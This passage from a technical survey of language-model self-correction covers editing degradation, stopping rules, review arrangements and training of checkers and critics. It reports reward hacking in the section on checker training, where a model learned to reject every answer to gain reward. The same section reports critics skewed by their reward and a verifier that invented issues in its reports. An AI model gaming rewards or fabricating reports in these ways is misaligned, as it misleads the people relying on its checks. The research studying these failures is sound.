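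A short test predicted the long-run result poorly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91 after two edits, but after 20 edits GPT-5 scored 48 and Kimi K2.5 scored 64. Assuming a constant rate also gives the wrong result here, though the error is in the opposite direction. If GPT-5.4 had lost the same share of its score in every round trip as in the first, it would have ended at about 56 instead of 71.5. Its decline slowed but didn't stop, and after 100 edits it scored 58.7.

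Longer documents suffered more damage. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91 on 1,000-token documents and 60 on 10,000-token documents. Tools for reading and writing files and running code didn't help, and GPT-5.4 scored 68.3 with them. Laban and colleagues note that their tool setup was basic and that the models often rewrote whole files anyway. Most models edited Python files with almost no loss.

These tasks required large reorganizations rather than corrections, so a system that changes one marked span should do much less damage per edit. The models also date from early 2026 or before, but later benchmarks still show related weaknesses. In *DocOps* (2026), agents did substantially worse on tasks that required keeping track of a document over many steps. In *WordEval* (2026), a November test of eight systems that edit Word files, even the strongest scored lower when it had to coordinate several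 edits.

Code can get worse in ways that tests don't detect. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents write a program and then extend it as the requirements grew, over 36 problems with 196 stages in total. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages. It passed all the tests for the newly added features at 28.1%, which means many of its failures came from requirements from earlier stages.

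The code also became harder to maintain. In 77% of runs, a growing share of the program's complexity ended up in functions that were already complicated, and in 75.5% the share of redundant code rose. Instructions to write cleaner code improved the initial code but didn't slow the decline. An acceptance check that only runs tests would approve many of these changes. The falling pass rates are harder to interpret, because later stages also required different features.

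### Rules for stopping

Wu, Liu and Shu (2026), in *CyberCorrect*, combine several stopping rules in one system built on GPT-4. After each revision, the system computes an error score between 0 and 1 from three signals: disagreement among five new solutions, the model's lowest stated confidence in any step, and whether each step follows from the one before. It then applies these rules:

- If the score has changed by less than 0.05, stop.
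- If the answer matches the one from two rounds earlier, return the version with the lowest score.
- If the score has risen by more than 0.1, restore the previous version.
- Stop after three rounds in any case.

On 440 reasoning tasks, the full system reached 79.8% accuracy, compared with 77.1% when it could not restore earlier versions. Accuracy was 73.4% with a limit of one round, 78.2% with two, 79.8% with three and 79.6% with four. Wu and colleagues tried these limits on the same tasks they used for the main result, so a limit of three may not be best elsewhere.

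Under the first rule, a score that stays at 0.6 also counts as stable, so the system returns an answer that it still rates as probably wrong. The score also takes a lot of computation. If the system samples new solutions for every check, three rounds require 20 solutions in addition to the answers themselves. A majority vote among five solutions scored 67.5%, but the study does not report a vote among 20 for comparison.

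Liu and Meng tested a method that adaptively decides when to stop revising. It prevented harmful rounds of revision, but asking the model how confident it was lowered accuracy by 3.8 percentage points.

The cheaper rules need less machinery:

| Rule | Extra computation | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| **Limit the number of rounds** | None | Fixes that would have come later |
| **Stop when an output repeats** | Almost none | The small chance that another attempt differs |
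| **Keep a revision only if the check approves it** | One check per version | Good revisions that the check rejects |
| **Restore the earlier version when tests fail** | One test run per version | Good revisions that fail a faulty test |

In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, stopping program repair after one attempt would have lost 47% of the improvement. Stopping when the model repeats a program is a better first measure for this task, because many failed runs had settled on one wrong program. Repetition doesn't show that the program is right, so the system should then start afresh or pass the task on instead of reporting success.

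A developer with labelled examples can also use the recovery and harm rates to limit the number of rounds. The developer measures both rates at each round on the current answers, and stops before the first round in which the ratio of recovery to harm falls below the break-even ratio for the current accuracy. This requires enough labelled answers to estimate a small harm rate.

Documents rarely come with a right answer, but many have properties that an edit should preserve. After a model splits a ledger and merges the parts, a program can check that the number of entries and the total are unchanged. This check would miss two swapped amounts, but it would catch a deleted entry while the previous version can still be restored.

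## One model or two: who should find and who should fix

A developer who has settled on a detector, a gate, a rewriter and an acceptance rule still has to choose which model does each job. One model can find and fix errors while it writes, or it can review its finished answer in a second call, either in the same session or in a new one that contains only the finished work. The developer can also train a separate model as a checker.

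| Arrangement | What the reviewer works from | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|
| **One pass** | Its own text so far | It builds on the error |
| **Same model, two calls** | The conversation that produced the answer | It repeats the answer, or changes it without finding the fault |
| **Same model, fresh context** | The finished work alone | It misses the same errors again |
| **Separately trained checker** | The problem and the answer | It learns to approve or reject too readily |

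### Finding and fixing in a single pass

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures how well models, as they write, correct errors planted in their reasoning. Each of seven models wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution to a mathematics problem. Llama 3.1 405B then altered a detail, such as a decimal point or an operator, and the original model continued as if it had written the altered text. The prompts did not mention any errors.

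In one problem, a worker earns 1.2 times the normal rate for overtime, but the altered text used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B first continued from the wrong rate, then wrote that the problem gives 1.2 and recalculated. The table shows the models' accuracy on GSM8K, in percent. In the last column, the altered text came from another model.

| Model | No planted error | Error in its own text | Error in another model's text |
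|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 |
| **QwQ 32B Preview** | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
| **Qwen 2.5 72B** | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 |
| **Gemma 2 27B** | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 |
| **Command R7B** | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 |

R1, a reasoning model, lost 7 points, while the three models with fewer than 30 billion parameters lost 77 to 79. QwQ is also a reasoning model, but it recovered far less often when it continued another model's text. Silver and colleagues found that its self-checking depended on the style of the text it was continuing.

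A model can reach the right final answer without noticing the error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes correcting a planted error from silently bypassing it, which means reaching the right answer without using the false statement. If someone changed step 1 of the bakery solution to "14 × 12 = 186" and the model still wrote that the shop sold 126 rolls, it would have bypassed the error. The recovery figures in the table count both outcomes. Silver and colleagues also suspect that their planted errors are easier to notice than a model's own, which could also make the figures too optimistic.

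Ordinary language models can't delete what they have written, so a mistake stays in the text and any correction has to come after it. In *Reviser*, Diab (2026) trained small models that write by controlling a cursor. At each step the model inserts a token, moves the cursor, deletes the token to the left of the cursor or stops, and a program applies the action to the text. A deletion shows that the model has rejected a token, and the next insertion shows its replacement, so an evaluator can score detection and correction separately even though both happen in one pass.

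Diab taught deletion with training examples in which the writer sometimes typed a wrong token taken from nearby text, deleted it and typed the right one. Diab left the wrong token out of the training signal, so the model learned to delete mistakes without learning to make them. The trained models had an 85 to 87% probability of deleting a token they had just repeated, and a 1 to 4% probability of deleting a correct token. At that second rate, a model would delete 2 to 8 correct tokens in a text of 200, though it could type them again. The models rarely caught wrong tokens that looked plausible, which account for most errors worth finding in an argument or a calculation.

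Diab also trained a cursor model to edit existing drafts, and compared it with a model of the same size that rewrites the whole draft. The cursor model scored 4.5 to 7.2 points higher on SARI, which compares the words a revision adds, deletes and keeps with those in reference revisions. It also needed a third as many steps. But the rewriting model was better at correcting grammar and at leaving correct text alone, which counts against the argument that local editing prevents overcorrection. The cursor model can leave a draft untouched with a single "stop", but it has to recognise that the draft needs no change. Both models had at most 300 million parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

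### Two calls to the same model

A second call lets the developer ask for a written critique before the revision. Two studies from 2022 compared this with asking for a revision directly. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* asked the model to revise its answer, either with or without a critique to work from, even when the answer had no obvious fault. It then used the model's own score to choose between the original and the revision. As a further baseline, the model wrote eight answers from scratch and kept the one with the best score.

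In *Constitutional AI* (2022), a model criticises and revises its own harmful responses. Writing a critique first made small models' revisions less harmful, but made no noticeable difference for large models. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, but its revisions were still generally less harmful than its original responses. The researchers kept the critique step, partly because it might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

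The large models gained nothing from the critiques, and a shortage of computation can't explain this because the version with critiques used more computation. The task may explain it, since a model can make almost any response milder without identifying exactly what was wrong, but it can't correct a subtraction that way.

In mathematics, a second call to an untrained model has also achieved little. In *PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a second attempt lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 53.2% to 52.4% and Llama 3 8B's from 28.7% to 26.6%. Qwen2.5-7B gained an average of 0.1 points across four sets of problems. These are small models, but the larger ones that Tao and colleagues compared with people hardly improved either.

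### Errors that models fix only in other people's text

One explanation for these results is that models treat their own text differently from text written by others. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same error in either the user's message or the model's reply. In the first case, the user asks for 1 + 1 and says the answer is 3. In the second, the user only asks the question, and the model's reply begins with the answer 3. If a model corrects the user's error but not the one in its own reply, it must have had the knowledge to fix both.

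Tsui defines the blind spot as one minus the ratio of a model's success rate on its own errors to its success rate on the user's errors. If a model reaches the right answer in 60 of 100 cases when the error is the user's and in 20 of 100 when the error is its own, the blind spot is 1 − 20/60, or 67%. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

The effect was much smaller for errors that models had really made. Tsui took errors that models had left uncorrected in their own answers and presented them as someone else's. The models then caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on how many of the errors the models had the knowledge to catch. Developers can also use it as a rough forecast of what they would gain by showing a model its own work as if it came from someone else. The model would still miss about nine in ten of these errors.

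Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89%. Qwen3-14B's average accuracy without thinking mode rose from 12% to 87%, slightly above the 84% it reached with thinking. However, every problem in these test sets contained an error, so "Wait" was only ever added where there was something to fix, as it would be if an oracle had detected the errors.

Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. On the GSM8K problems, the blind spot was 69% for Llama 3.3 70B but slightly negative for a version that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning traces. Tsui attributes the difference to training data. In several ordinary training sets, at least half the examples contain no correction markers such as "wait" or "however". In two sets written by reasoning models, the median examples contain 30 and 170. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by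 76%. A fresh context is therefore less useful to a reasoning model, at least for overcoming the blind spot.

### Reviewing in a fresh session

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) is a more practical test that uses longer pieces of work. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them in four ways. The scores are in percent.

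| Review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Same session, one review** | The whole conversation | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| **Same session, second review** | The conversation and the first review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |
| **New session with the request** | The original request and the work | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| **New session, work only** | The work | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |

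A review in a fresh session clearly beat a second review in the old one. It beat a single review in the old session by only 1.5 points, which could be chance. But a reviewer in a fresh session has much less to read, about 5,000 tokens instead of a conversation of 50,000 or more.

The first version of Song's paper claimed, based on the first of three runs, that the fresh session was better than all three alternatives. Song later excluded one of the runs with a single same-session review because its records might not have been raw model output. The fresh session's lead over a single review would be statistically significant only if that run were included.

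The model also reviewed in Korean in the old session and in English in the new ones, which complicates the comparison. English may have helped the model reason but may have lowered its score, because the scoring program compared its findings with descriptions in Korean. The experiment also ended with the list of findings, so it didn't test whether one list would lead to better repairs than another.

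### How earlier repairs change a reviewer

Unrelated text in a model's context can affect how it reviews a piece of work. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, gave three open models mathematical solutions from ProcessBench to check. Some checks followed an exchange, still in the context, in which the same model had checked and repaired the solution to a different problem. As a control, other checks followed an exchange of the same length about an unrelated task.

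The earlier repair reduced false alarms by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with the control in every combination of three models and five wordings. For one of the wordings, the table compares a check after an earlier repair with a check that had no earlier exchange in its context.

| Model | False alarms on right solutions (%) | Wrong solutions flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.6-27B** | 18.5 → 15.7 | 90.8 → 90.5 |
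| **Qwen3.6-35B** | 23.2 → 19.7 | 90.1 → 88.5 |
| **Ministral 3 14B** | 69.1 → 62.6 | 96.9 → 95.7 |

The models became less willing to flag anything, but Mazaheri and Mazaheri detected no improvement in how well the models told right solutions from wrong ones. The shift was still useful in this test. The researchers read 50 of Ministral's false alarms and found that 41 were simply wrong. In one, Ministral conceded that a multiplication was right but called its "unit isolation" logically inconsistent. In a batch of 900 right solutions and 100 wrong ones, the changed threshold would lead Ministral to raise about 59 fewer false alarms and miss about one more error. That could still be a bad trade where missed errors are dangerous, such as when a hospital checks doses.

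When the two Qwen models reasoned before answering, they raised far fewer false alarms even before the repair. The earlier repair still cut false alarms by just over one percentage point, but it no longer measurably improved overall accuracy. Two Gemma models didn't follow the pattern, and one raised more false alarms after a repair. Mazaheri and Mazaheri had excluded both from the main analysis because explicit instructions to be strict or lenient hardly affected them.

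The model never reviewed the solution it had repaired, so leniency towards its own work does not explain this result. For the Qwen models, labelling the earlier repair as the model's own or as another model's also made almost no difference. A developer who reuses one long session for many checks should therefore measure the false alarm rate in such a session, because a rate measured in a fresh session may not apply.

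### A different model as the reviewer

A reviewer from another company may make different mistakes. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) gave the same 30 pieces of work to GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. A single fresh-session review by Claude had found about 27% of the planted errors on average. Two such reviews found 42.7% between them, while one by Claude and one by another model found 56.7%. Adding a second review therefore seems to have raised the share by roughly 15 points, and using a different model for it by roughly another 15.

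The second gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than its independence from Claude, because the mixed pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by GPT-5.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is just as independent of Claude, scored below Claude's own review in the old session. There is some evidence that different models find different errors. When two sessions of one model reviewed the work, 52% of the errors found were found by both, compared with 37 to 46% when the reviewers were different models. That overlap is still large, and Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models in which, on one leaderboard, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

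Combining reviews also accumulates their false alarms. For each piece of work, a fresh review by Claude listed about three findings that matched no planted error, compared with 1.4 that did. Some of the unmatched findings may be real faults that nobody planted, but a rewriter that acts on every finding will make many changes for each error it fixes.

### Training one model for both roles

Training might teach a model to correct itself, but the obvious methods have unwanted side effects. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced SCoRe, an early method that trains a model to answer twice. In reinforcement learning, the model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. If both answers earn a reward for being right, the model can learn to improve its first answer, or to give its best answer first and repeat it. Both strategies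 earn the same reward on the training problems, and ordinary training led the model to repeat its answer.

SCoRe counters this in two stages. The first stage trains the second answer while keeping the first answer close to what the original model would write, so the two can't become identical. The second stage trains both answers and gives extra reward for improvement from the first to the second. None of these rewards requires the model to state whether its first answer was wrong.

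Training a model on planted errors and their corrections would take less compute. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, using a method much like Diab's, which excluded the error itself from the training signal. It brought no significant improvement, even on simple artificial tasks. The models' own errors differed from the planted ones, and when a model caught its own error, it often made the same mistake again. Tsui's more successful training used traces from reasoning models, which contain natural corrections, but Tsui tested the result on planted errors. The two findings are therefore compatible, and they suggest that developers should test a trained model on mistakes it has made itself.

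Jiang and colleagues gave a single model two explicit roles. In their method, PAG, the model answers, then writes a verdict on its answer, and revises only if the verdict is "wrong". It earns rewards for correct answers and for accurate verdicts. The table shows Qwen2.5-1.5B's percentage accuracy on MATH-500.

| Training | First answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 53.2 | 52.4 |
| **One answer** | 61.6 | 62.4 |
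| **Two answers, no verdict** | 62.1 | 64.0 |
| **SCoRe, as rebuilt by Jiang and colleagues** | 61.9 | 63.9 |
| **PAG** | 62.2 | 65.2 |

Training raised the final score by almost 13 points, of which 9 came from better first answers. Revision added 3 points with PAG and 2 with SCoRe. With the larger Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over four sets of problems, revision added 2.0 points with PAG and 2.6 with SCoRe. PAG still had the higher final score, 38.3% compared with SCoRe's 37.4%, because its first answers were better. So explicit verdicts may have helped the model solve problems more than they helped it revise.

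Training made the 1.5-billion-parameter model's verdicts on its own answers useful. It approved 91% of its right answers and rejected 66% of its wrong ones, up from 53% and 4% before training. A checker that approves only about half the right answers should reject far more than 4% of the wrong ones, so many of the untrained model's verdicts were probably unreadable, and part of the gain may come from better formatting.

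### How a checker learns to reject everything

PAG works only if each verdict is rewarded only for its own accuracy. When Jiang and colleagues also counted the reward for the revised answer towards the verdict, the model learned to call every answer wrong.

Suppose, as in the gating example, that a revision fixes 30% of wrong answers and breaks 10% of right ones. If the model is rewarded only for the accuracy of its verdict, it should call an answer wrong when the answer is more than 50% likely to be wrong. But a verdict of "wrong" also leads to another answer, which earns its own reward if it is right. If that reward also counts toward the verdict, the model gains by rejecting any answer that is more than about 7% likely to be wrong. Once the model learns to leave right answers alone during revision, the threshold falls to zero, and the model maximizes its reward by rejecting every answer.

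A separately trained checker can develop similar habits. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes CTRL, which rewards a critic when another model's revised program passes its tests. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when a critic's only reward comes from the revision. They tried three such rewards:

| Reward | Right stays right | Right becomes wrong | Wrong becomes right | Wrong stays wrong | Resulting critic |
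|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Final answer** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Too cautious |
| **Change from first answer** | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | Too cautious |
| **Extra for corrections** | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Too aggressive |

The first two rewards favour the same critiques because, for any given first answer, they differ by a fixed amount. If the rewriter seldom fixes anything, approving the answer is usually the safer choice, which may be why both rewards produced cautious critics. Under the third reward, the penalty for breaking a right answer is only a fifth of the bonus for fixing a wrong one. With the same example rates, this encourages the critic to reject an answer once it is 6% likely to be wrong, compared with 25% under the first two.

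All three rewards have a more basic fault, which is that they judge the critic by the rewriter's final answer. If the critic correctly rejects a wrong answer but the rewriter fails to fix it, the critic earns nothing, just as if it had approved the answer. If the critic wrongly rejects a right answer and the rewriter ignores the criticism, the critic earns the full reward. Xi and colleagues found that each reward made the critic better at judging either right or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind.

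Their own method first rewards the critic only for accurate verdicts. A second stage also rewards it when the final answer is right. On MATH problems, the critic's verdicts on answers by Qwen2.5-7B were 85% accurate, compared with 71% for a critic trained as in CTRL. Final answers were 58.4% accurate, compared with 53.9% for CTRL and 45.7% without a critic.

A critic must judge answers accurately and also give feedback the rewriter can use. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the full method reached 48.6%, compared with 45.9% when training stopped after the first stage. Leaving the verdict reward out of the second stage gave 47.3%, so the two rewards appear to work better together.

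### Checking the checker's reports

A checker can give an accurate verdict but invent the reasons for it. Suppose a proof has a real gap in its fourth line, and the checker rejects it because of an imaginary gap in its second. If the reward is based only on the verdict, the checker is still rewarded. A rewriter that follows its report may then damage the sound second line and leave the real gap open.

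*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) adds a second check, called meta-verification, that examines the verifier's report. The paper reports that this largely reduced the number of issues the verifier invented. The developers alternated between improving the verifier and using it to train the model that writes proofs. That model also learned to look for and fix problems in its own work before submitting it.

A second check of this kind can remove false reports but can't supply missing ones. If the verifier misses the gap in the fourth line, the second checker has no report to examine. The second checker may also make the same mistakes as the first, particularly if both started from the same model. The extra check may also discard some true reports, so a developer should measure the recall of the combined checks as well as their precision.

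### Generators, verifiers and revisers in mathematics

Research mathematics has become a prominent application of separate roles. Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which runs on a version of the Gemini Deep Think model, has a generator that writes a solution, a verifier that checks it and a reviser that changes it. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how a researcher states a problem in ordinary language and the system repeats these steps until it reaches a conclusion it rates as reliable.

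According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Aletheia worked autonomously on four problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It also solved 6 of the 10 problems in FirstProof, a set of research questions whose solutions mathematicians had not yet published. Another system that alternates between verifying and refining solved 5 of the 6 problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, far more than those models solved without it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, November 2026) covers three agents that write proofs and a separate agent, OSVerify, that checks them.

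Systems that write proofs have a particular reason to use a verifier. When a problem has a numerical answer, a system can solve it many times and take the most common result. But two correct proofs rarely match word for word, so a verifier has to read and judge each one.

These successes show that systems with separate roles can solve very hard problems. They don't show how much the separation contributes, because the loop also gives the model many more attempts. To test whether revision helps, a developer could have the generator write as many proofs as the same amount of computation allows, have the verifier pick the best, and check whether the full loop solves more problems. Comparing the loop with a version that uses one prompt to both verify and revise would measure the effect of splitting those two roles.

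### Separating the split from extra computation and new information

Two studies have compared correction with extra attempts for numerical answers. Xi and colleagues generated sets of three outputs (an answer, a critique and a revision) and took a majority vote among the revised answers. This gave better results than a vote among three times as many independent answers. Both methods used the same number of outputs, so the gain did not come from generating more.

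Jiang and colleagues found that a vote among eight answers, each with one round of self-correction, beat a vote among at least 32 independent answers. They describe this as a fourfold reduction in computation, but they seem to count only the answers. Eight first answers, eight verdicts and up to eight revisions make as many as 24 outputs, so the true reduction is probably smaller.

Neither result isolates the effect of splitting the task, because training had given the models new information. The checkers learned from problems with known answers, and in Xi's experiment the rewriter had also trained on 12,000 examples of revision. If one model plays both roles, its corrections count as intrinsic because it receives no outside help while running, even though it learned to judge answers from an outside source. A second model can also add information that the first one lacks, as GPT-5.4 may have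 done when it reviewed Claude's work.

The comparisons of critiques in *Constitutional AI* and of review sessions in Song's experiment, which used models not specifically trained to find or fix errors, give less support for separating detection from correction. Neither study tested a current reasoning model on problems with checkable answers, where an explicit search for errors helps more.

The closest thing to a controlled test is a variant of PAG in which the model wrote a verdict but revised its answer regardless. The model, the training problems and the verdict stayed the same. The variant did worse than PAG, even though it used more computation by revising every answer. The model soon learned to repeat its first answer, as it had when it wasn't asked for a verdict. In that experiment, the benefit of a separate verdict came from using it to decide whether to revise.
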